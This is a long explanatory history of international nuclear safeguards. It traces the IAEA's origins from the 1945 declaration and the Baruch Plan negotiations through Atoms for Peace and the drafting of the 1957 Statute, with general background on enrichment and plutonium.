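# How the IAEA and Nuclear Safeguards Evolved, from the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

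## What nuclear safeguards are and why they were needed

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna that has operated since 1957. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

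The idea of nuclear safeguards predates the IAEA. In November 1945, three months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered in a joint declaration to exchange basic scientific literature on atomic energy, but only once enforceable safeguards against its destructive use could be devised. Fischer (2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*), a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's founding Statute and then spent 25 years on its staff, counts this as the first public proposal of the idea. The leaders conceded in the same declaration that no such system would by itself stop a nation "bent on aggression" from making atomic weapons (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

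### The same materials serve reactors and bombs

Nuclear reactors and bombs both depend on a chain reaction, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs a neutron, splits, and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The reaction stays at a steady rate in a reactor but grows uncontrolled in a bomb. Isotopes are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons, and an isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy can readily split it. The most important fissile isotopes are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In arms control, "fissile material" more narrowly means highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb.

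Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share, and it is slow and expensive because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* explains. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines "high enriched uranium" as uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235.

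Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages make it look, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Ignoring losses, one kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 143 kilograms of natural uranium, but in only 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. Reaching 4 per cent therefore means removing about 118 kilograms of uranium-238, and going on to 90 per cent means removing only another 24. The mass removed is a rough guide to the work an enrichment plant must do, not an exact measure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' explainer, a country that can already enrich uranium often needs just months to turn power-plant uranium into weapons-grade uranium, a period called its "breakout time".

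The other route uses plutonium, which barely exists in nature but is made in any reactor that burns uranium. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Before a state can use that plutonium in fuel or a weapon, it has to extract it from the spent fuel through a chemical process called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates reprocessing as easier than enrichment because it separates different elements by well-established chemistry, whereas enrichment has to separate isotopes of the same element. However, spent fuel is highly radioactive, which provides some protection while the plutonium stays inside it.

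### Why the material is the place to look

*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the United States Congress, divides the making of a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the fissile material, building a device around it, and fitting the device to a means of delivery. It describes production as the "first, and most difficult" stage. The enrichment techniques then in use all needed complex and expensive facilities, whereas the basic principles of bomb design had been widely known for decades and governments could not control them. Three decades later, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar point in Live Science's *Why is it still so hard to make nuclear weapons?*, saying that producing enough sufficiently pure fissile material takes considerable industrial capacity.

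Anyone trying to slow the spread of nuclear weapons tracks nuclear material, because knowledge of weapon design cannot be erased. An enrichment plant is a large facility with an owner and a fixed location, and the material can be weighed as it enters and leaves.

Many of these plants have a legitimate civil purpose. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that many commercial enrichment plants could make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year or more if their operators reconfigured them. Converting an older gaseous diffusion plant would take a very long time, and inspectors would almost certainly notice, but a gas centrifuge plant could in theory be converted more easily. Even a pilot-scale reprocessing plant can separate enough plutonium for weapons.

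The Office of Technology Assessment also judged that diverting material from commercial facilities is neither the easiest nor the most efficient way to get a weapon. Plutonium from a power reactor in normal operation is harder to use in a weapon and gives a less predictable explosion, and no military programme known in 1993 had relied on it. States that wanted bombs had generally made material specifically for them. Inspectors therefore have to worry about both the diversion of material from civil plants and weapons programmes that never use those plants.

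### What the word covers

The IAEA Statute does not define "safeguards". Neither does the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, nor do the agreements those states sign with the IAEA. Carlson and colleagues, who note this gap, trace the early usage to the IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, which described measures "to prevent loss or diversion" of materials. The IAEA's current glossary describes safeguards as the technical means by which the agency *verifies* whether states are meeting their commitments. "Verify" is more accurate, because inspectors cannot prevent a government from removing its own material. Inspections can make it likely that others find out soon, and the hope is that this prospect deters governments from trying. According to the glossary, safeguards cannot provide absolute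 assurance.

The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and remains, and the state reports those figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit, compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and count or measure the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a store is intact, inspectors have good reason to think the contents have not changed since the last visit.

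Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, which under the agreements that the NPT requires means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase makes the inspectors' job much easier, since they do not have to find a bomb, or even a plan for one. The agreements leave a gap because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use. A state may, by arrangement with the IAEA, withdraw declared material from safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, for example.

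How much inspectors examine in a country depends on the kind of agreement it has signed. Single-plant safeguards, which the IAEA calls "item-specific", cover only the plants, equipment or material named in an agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

### Correct and complete

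Suppose a state with a comprehensive agreement declares one research reactor and a store of forty fuel assemblies. Inspectors count forty assemblies in the store, check the seals, and measure a few to make sure they are not dummies. This establishes that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, because the state could have a second store or an enrichment plant two hundred kilometres away that it did not declare. A declaration is complete if it covers everything the state had to declare. Material or work that the state was obliged to report but did not is called undeclared activities.

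Checking correctness and checking completeness call for different kinds of evidence. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, describe the older checks on correctness as mostly quantitative. An inspector goes to a known place to test a given number. Checking completeness means seeking assurance that something does not exist anywhere in a country, so there is no given number or place to start from. The procedures for this use all relevant information about the state and yield a qualitative judgement. The question of completeness rarely arose under single-plant safeguards, because a second reactor elsewhere does not breach an agreement that covers only one.

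Under a comprehensive agreement, the question of whether a state has declared everything does arise, and lawyers have disagreed about who may ask it. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the NPT offered no "hunting license" to check for undeclared plants, although the IAEA could request special inspections, which go beyond routine ones, if it had reason to. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that comprehensive agreements should serve to verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends that position as legally sound because the agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material, so the IAEA may check for all of it. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a reply to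 a leading defender of the IAEA's authority, calls this a "revisionist" argument that dates from the aftermath of the 1990–91 Gulf War and that the United States has championed ever since.

### Who inspects, who judges and who enforces

The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under its Director General, does the day-to-day work and includes the inspectors. It had about 2,300 people across all the agency's tasks, including safeguards, according to IAEA lecture slides from about 2010. The General Conference is the assembly of all member states, which numbered 151 at that date. The Board of Governors sits between the two and today has 35 member states. It approves the safeguards rules and decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The first Board, in 1957, had 23 members (Wedekind 1997, *Years in Review*).

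If inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the Board. If the Board agrees, it formally finds the state in non-compliance, calls on it to fix the breach "forthwith", and reports the case to all IAEA members and to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can end its assistance and ask for the return of what it supplied. Heavier penalties are up to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) can veto such a decision, and these are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

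Governments sit on the Board, so a finding of non-compliance is political as well as technical. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* describes how the Secretariat reported specific cases in Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt from 2003 on, and judges the Board's responses inconsistent. Iran maintained that the Board's February 2006 decision to send its case to the Security Council had no legal basis.

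### The main steps, and two ways to read them

The IAEA developed this safeguards system in steps. The table lists the main ones, with dates from the IAEA glossary, Carlson and colleagues, Fischer, and Wedekind.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada publicly propose safeguards (November) |
| 1946 | The United States puts forward the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy; the Soviet Union rejects it |
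| 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech (8 December) |
| 1957 | The IAEA's Statute enters into force (29 July) |
| 1961 | The Board approves the first safeguards rules, for reactors below 100 megawatts of heat output (31 January) |
| 1965 | The Board approves broader single-plant rules, for reactors of all sizes |
| 1968–1972 | The NPT opens for signature (1 July 1968) and enters into force (5 March 1970); the Board approves the model comprehensive safeguards agreement (20 April 1971), which the IAEA publishes in 1972 |
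| 1991 | The discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, exposes the limits of inspection |
| 1997 | The Board approves the model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that widens reporting and access (15 May) |

Coverage and access mostly increase down the table. One possible explanation is planned sequencing, the view that the founders deliberately set up a weak institution as a first step towards a stronger one. Continuity between the stages can be read as support for this view. Fischer, for instance, writes that the single-plant rules of the 1960s gave the NPT a tested verification system on which to build. As early as 1946, a US government committee passed on its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin". But the report proposed strong international control, so those words are evidence of patience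 more than of a deliberately weak start.

According to the shock-driven view of reform, each strengthening of safeguards came because an event had exposed a failure. The obvious example is Iraq, whose programme led, in Fischer's account, to a "fundamental review" of a system the Board had approved twenty years earlier. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

The two views imply different documentary evidence. If the founders planned the sequence, documents from before each event should show that they intended the next stage, perhaps with unused powers already in the rules. If shocks drove it, stronger proposals should appear early, fail, and then pass soon after something goes wrong. Both views could be partly right, since people can plan for growth and still need a scandal to get it. The dispute over completeness also bears on this question. If the 1971 model agreement already gave the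 IAEA authority to look for undeclared material, then the Iraq case pushed the agency to use a power it had held for twenty years. If Arms Control Law is right, the agency gained that power only after the shock.

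## Deciding what to control: the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1952

In 1945 there were two ways to keep civil atomic energy from being used for bombs. An international body could own and run the dangerous plants itself, or governments could keep their plants and let foreign inspectors check them, the approach the IAEA later adopted. The Americans who first studied the question closely wanted international ownership because they thought inspection alone would fail.

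### The offer of November 1945

As early as the summer of 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr gave no specifics on verification, the stages of control or existing weapons, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose *International Control of Powerful Technology* studies the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about artificial intelligence.

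In their declaration of 15 November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders conceded that no nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to share basic science at once with any country that shared its own, but would share detailed industrial know-how only once enforceable safeguards existed.

The leaders also asked the United Nations to set up a commission with four tasks: to spread basic science, keep atomic energy peaceful, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, and devise safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The commission was to work in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The leaders suggested exchanging scientists in the first stage and surveying raw materials in the second. They did not say at which stage the United States would give up its bombs.

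American officials started on that question within weeks. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, proposed a sequence that began with scientific exchange, moved on to UN inspection, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. In December the State Department loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the looser version to a conference in Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it, with 12 members, on 24 January 1946.

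### The case against relying on inspectors

The United States now needed a plan to put to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three executives, from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) came out in March 1946 and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

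The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but they changed their minds, partly because civil and military work overlap. If nations may run reactors and separate plutonium but promise not to build bombs, only that promise and the inspectors' vigilance keep the plutonium out of weapons. Each government will fear that its rivals are cheating, which gives it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

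The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. An inspector could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of, so the inspecting agency would have to know as much as the people it was inspecting. But few good scientists would want a career of auditing and policing. By one estimate, guarding a single nationally run gaseous diffusion plant would take a staff of 300, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. The consultants expected Americans to resent such checks as much as anybody.

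Barnard and colleagues proposed changing what counted as a violation. If a country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine can't tell from that alone whether the country is breaking the rules, and has to track where the ore goes. If only an international agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation as soon as it opens, and nobody has to prove a motive. The same goes for plutonium reactors and enrichment plants. They thought this change would shrink the task of detection to "quite manageable proportions".

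The argument relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. The argument also relied on a guess that rich deposits occurred in few enough places for one agency to survey them all.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called their proposed agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, to recognise any new route to the bomb before anyone else took it. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting the raw material, making fissile material in sufficient quantity and quality, or turning that material into a weapon.

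Everything else would stay with governments and companies, under licence. That covered radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority's own plants would have to make that fuel and would generate power in the process, so the consultants estimated that the Authority would produce about half of all atomic power.

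Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the scheme. The consultants admitted that a state could remove the denaturant with great effort. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That seems too strong for uranium, which can be diluted with uranium-238, as ordinary power-plant fuel is, but it is close to right for plutonium.

The Authority would still carry out inspections. Its geologists would need a lasting right to return to any region, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors, officially to give advice. If the Authority suspected secret work in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to open the site. This procedure resembled the later special inspection.

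The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the rest. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force. A critic could fairly reply that spreading the plants meant building ones capable of making bomb material in countries that had no such plants.

This drastic plan got surprisingly far inside the only government that had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to public fear of atomic war, the sense after 1945 that ordinary politics had failed, the wider effort to build new international institutions, and the scientists, who lobbied hard and had great prestige.

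### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American position. Baruch gave the speech, known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), at the commission's opening on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority, its monopoly on explosives research, and the reasoning about unlawful mines, but he softened the ownership of raw materials. The Authority would bring uranium under its "dominion", with controls that varied from deposit to deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as moving mining and refining back to private industry.

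Baruch's major addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for having a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running dangerous projects without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch wanted these rules because he thought a debate in the Council could use up the time available to respond. He estimated that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

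Baruch also insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the nations had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the punishments for violations. Before then, it would release information in instalments, starting with enough for delegates to understand the proposal, then more once countries ratified the treaty, and more again as each stage required.

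Much of this timetable was already in the earlier plan, though later writers tend to say that Baruch hardened a gentler one. Acheson's committee had written in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. The consultants had assured readers that America would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point in the transition, and had made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Baruch made the conditions explicit and added the clause about the veto.

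### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft international convention to prohibit atomic weapons. Countries would promise not to make or use them and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, each state would punish violators under its own laws, and two UN committees, one to exchange information and one to oversee compliance, would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

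The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by citing past bans that had not held, such as those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* in Papers Past. Gromyko conceded little. At the end of July he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports. But he insisted that the Security Council could impose sanctions under his plan.

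The Soviet position then shifted a little. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), which draws on Stalin's papers, traces the shift to October 1946, when Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. That month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet terms, and Stalin approved within two days. By the end of 1946 both governments had accepted, on paper, a ban and some form of inspection.

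### Who gives up what, and when

What they could not settle was which came first. The table sets out the two sequences as their authors first proposed them.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with | A treaty with fixed penalties and no veto, then a survey of uranium and thorium everywhere | A treaty banning the making and use of atomic weapons |
| Continues with | The Authority takes over dangerous activities, stage by stage | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
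| Ends with | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | International control, subject to the veto |
| If it collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs, and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and nobody has checked the Soviet mines and laboratories |

The last row shows why the two sides could not simply compromise. Only the United States had bombs to give up. The Soviet Union had to give up secrecy about its territory, which it could not regain once foreign geologists had seen the deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could break off after the early stages having lost very little. The Soviet sequence had the opposite fault, since its three-month deadline would have disarmed the only nuclear power long before any inspectorate could start work.

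Another question was who would decide that a stage was complete. The text that Baruch submitted in December, which Gromyko cabled home in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), gave that decision to the UN commission itself, where the Soviet Union could usually count on only one other vote, Poland's.

Barnard and colleagues had seen this problem. They wrote that the timing of the steps might decide whether nations accepted the controls but would not affect whether the controls worked, so they left it to the diplomats. That was reasonable as engineering, but any country that joined would have to live through the transition before the full system was in place, and the talks broke down over that transition.

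### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Days later, in a published letter accepting Baruch's resignation, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan.

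In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. According to the US Energy Department's history, on its OSTI site, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The arguments had hardly changed by 1948. A Soviet directive from that November, in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, told delegates to treat a proposed system of national production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

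Both bomb programmes continued throughout. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The commission had already stalled that summer. The General Assembly formally dissolved it in January 1952 and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, dates the dissolution to 1949, the year the commission's work stopped.

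### Why the plan failed

Stalin's pursuit of his own bomb is the obstacle to agreement that is hardest to dismiss. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway's article for the Wilson Center shows that Stalin and Molotov took great care over the wording of Soviet proposals, but Holloway warns against concluding that they thought agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was speaking in hindsight and had his own role to explain, but his account fits what Stalin did.

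Baruch probably did not spoil a real chance of agreement, although Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rejected his version immediately. That report would also have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory and put Soviet uranium under an international owner. Baruch's clause on the veto does seem to have been a mistake, because it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse and gained the United States almost nothing. As Zaidi and Dafoe also argue, if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be the threat of war, with or without a vote in the Council.

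They also think that neither government negotiated in good faith for long. On their account, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946 and carried on for propaganda, while Moscow wanted bad publicity for the Americans and information about their programme. They mention, but do not adopt, one historian's view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. The charge of insincerity does not fit the consultants, who by all appearances believed what they wrote. Insincerity was also partly a result of the other causes, since a government that expects a refusal has little reason to improve its offer.

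Secrecy had critics inside Washington from the beginning. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, argued that nobody could hide facts of nature and that trying would push the Soviets into a secret programme. Oppenheimer later accused American politicians of preaching openness while guarding their secrets. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why international control had failed, but not the whole reason. He also blamed his own government for relying on UN forums instead of dealing with Moscow at the highest level. More candour might have built some trust, but it is hard to see how it would have changed the balance halfway through the process. Soviet spies were also already getting information out of Los Alamos.

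Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Their conclusion still seems right, because there is little reason to think a fairer timetable would have stopped Stalin, though it might have embarrassed him.

The episode does not fit well with the view that safeguards developed in a planned sequence, because the strongest design came first and failed. Its stages were meant to lead to international ownership within years, and its drafters had considered and rejected relying on inspection instead. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001), a doctoral thesis that compares the 1940s designs with what governments later built, finds that governments knowingly accepted the weaknesses of national programmes under inspection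 because they believed an imperfect system was better than none. By the 1950s prospectors had also shown that uranium was more abundant than the consultants had thought, so an agency that owned every mine was no longer practical even in theory. When Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, he left the mines and plants with the governments that had them.

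## Founding an agency states would join: Atoms for Peace and the 1957 Statute

By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had tried international ownership and then secrecy, and neither had kept other countries from the bomb. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred the government from sharing even industrial know-how with foreign countries until effective safeguards existed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb anyway, and Britain followed in October 1952. American companies had also begun to fear losing their markets to the British and Canadians, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997).

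An advisory panel under Oppenheimer had urged Washington to tell the public frankly about the arms race, and to agree on limits with Moscow so that neither side would have to fear a "sudden knockout blow". Eisenhower asked his speechwriter, C. D. Jackson, to work this into an address, but the first drafts described little except catastrophe. In September 1953, Eisenhower himself appears to have come up with the more hopeful idea that the nuclear powers would give fissile material to a common pool for peaceful use.

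### The bank of fissile material

Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December. The governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would give the agency some of their uranium and fissile material. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to medicine, agriculture and especially electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower promised to submit to Congress any plan that would encourage research into peaceful uses, begin to reduce the world's atomic stockpiles, show that the great powers put human aspirations before armaments, and open a new channel for talks.

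The disarmament part is the least familiar today. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), explains that the agency would draw down the American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough for a surprise attack, and would eventually monitor a freeze on making more. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the United States has material for 1,000 bombs, the Soviet Union has material for 300, and a surprise attack takes 200. If each gives up 150 bombs' worth, the Soviet Union no longer has enough for an attack, but the United States still has enough for 850 bombs. The United States would have to give up more than 800 bombs' worth to fall below the threshold as well. Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to private talks, and equal contributions would have favored the side with the larger stock.

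The scheme was attractive because the agency could measure the nuclear material a country contributed without knowing how much it had kept. Eisenhower stressed that work could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at complete worldwide inspection. This avoided the dispute over access to Soviet territory that had hampered the Baruch Plan. It also meant that nobody could check whether the contributions were reducing the two countries' stockpiles, because nobody would know how much material remained in either country.

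### The Soviet turn

Moscow at first repeated its 1946 position that a ban on atomic weapons had to come before anything else. Foreign Minister Molotov also objected that peaceful reactors would spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official who later led the US delegation to the SALT I arms talks, recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the point better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how Washington proposed to stop the spread, Smith wrote, the best answer the Americans could give was that "ways could be found".

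The Americans decided to go ahead without the Soviets if necessary, and told Moscow so on 1 May 1954. But they did not want to hand over their own nuclear material to an international body unless the Soviets did the same. In November their UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that the agency might work better as a clearing house, passing requests from buyers to suppliers, than as a custodian. The plan for the agency to hold a bank of nuclear material was therefore in doubt before anyone had drafted a statute. The General Assembly unanimously endorsed the creation of the agency on 4 December 1954.

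Eight countries negotiated the first full draft in Washington in 1955: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five were included because they produced uranium. The eight planned to settle the text and set up the agency before inviting other countries to join. The draft required very little of members, who would have to pay their share of the costs and accept inspection only if they took the agency's help.

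On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and take part in a study of safeguards, and it offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. *History of the IAEA* places this in the thaw after Stalin's death and calls such an agreement inconceivable during his last years. Competition probably mattered too. Congress had loosened the McMahon Act in 1954, and the United States signed its first agreement under the new law, with Turkey, in May 1955. Senator John Pastore had warned that if the Soviets were first to bring nuclear power to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle", and Moscow had the same reason not to leave nuclear assistance to the Americans.

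Hopes for nuclear power were then at their height. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that scientists would control nuclear fusion within two decades. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Governments that even partly believed these predictions wanted a place in the agency that would distribute nuclear fuel.

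### Seats and inspections

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the Washington group on 27 February 1956. The twelve countries produced a text very close to the final Statute in eight weeks. The hardest subjects were custody of nuclear material, who would sit on the Board of Governors, and how far inspectors' powers would extend.

India solved the first problem. Its delegation divided the world into eight regions and proposed lasting seats for the five states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", with uranium production counting towards the ranking. Each region without one of those five would get a seat for its leading state. The formula named no countries, but everyone understood that the five would be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and that the regional seats would go to Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia.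 Belgium and Portugal would alternate in one further seat, and Czechoslovakia and Poland in another, so all twelve drafters could expect to sit on the Board at least every other year. Ten elected members and a seat for a supplier of technical assistance brought the total to 23.

India was much less helpful on inspection. The Americans proposed detailed procedures modelled on those in their own supply agreements. India wanted to postpone the subject until the agency was running, and then treat countries case by case. It also objected to safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS research reactor. France backed India on uranium because it resented American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The United States, Britain and Canada conceded little, but India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

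The Soviet Union secured a clause requiring the agency to notify the UN Security Council if its work raised questions of international security. No state has a veto on the agency's Board, which finds violations by majority vote. But Moscow could still veto any serious penalty in the Council, the kind of veto Baruch had tried to prevent.

### The conference of 1956

Eighty-two states sent delegations to New York on 20 September 1956 to review the draft. The twelve states that had drafted it had also written the rules of procedure in their own favour. An amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the participating states, and delegations had only eight working days to propose one. Apart from the old dispute over which government represented China, the only major disagreement was over safeguards, which several developing countries compared to neo-colonialism.

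Bhabha led the opposition for India with three arguments. One clause would have required states to deposit with the agency any plutonium they recovered beyond the needs of their existing reactors, and he said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that accepted help. He thought safeguards on natural uranium were unfair because countries with their own uranium could use it without inspection. He also objected that safeguards would pass from one generation of material to the next. If a country burned uranium from the agency, the plutonium it made would come under safeguards, and so would any plutonium made with that plutonium, so a country that had once asked for help would always be subject to inspection.

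The last complaint was accurate, but ending inspection after the first generation would have been worse, because a state could then turn supplied uranium into uninspected plutonium by running its reactor. The complaint about uranium deposits was fair and had no good answer as long as safeguards applied only to countries that asked for help. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on the deposit clause. The final text lets a state keep the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors already running or under construction. The state must deposit the rest, and can have it back promptly on request for the same uses.

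Thailand made the addition that later mattered most. The draft allowed the agency to inspect its own projects and, when the parties asked, supply deals between states. Thailand proposed that the agency could also apply safeguards "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy. Some delegations thought this naive, believing that no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The conference accepted it, and the committee that tidied up the text did not bother to write a clause on who would pay. Thailand's provision later became a legal basis for inspection under the NPT.

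The Thai amendment is the best evidence in the negotiations for planned sequencing. *History of the IAEA* calls it obviously inspired by the United States, and quotes an April 1957 law-review article in which Bechhoefer and Stein thought the agency's functions would let it take on universal safeguards "if and when the Great Powers agree". So some people saw room for growth from the start. But the sceptics let the clause through because they expected nobody to use it, so it is hard to call their acceptance part of a plan. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich takes a position in between, writing that the founders had "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded, a global nonproliferation mandate" (quoted in Reyes 2024, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*).

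The conference approved the text on 23 October 1956, and 81 nations signed it over the next three months. Within days of the vote, Israel had invaded Egypt, soon followed by Britain and France, and Soviet troops were suppressing the Hungarian uprising. The talks might well have failed if they had run a few weeks longer.

### Strong powers with a narrow reach

Article II of the IAEA Statute sets out what historians call the agency's dual mandate. The agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that the assistance it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. This condition is stricter than the NPT, which allows nuclear material to be used as submarine fuel, but it covers only this assistance, not all of the members' nuclear activities.

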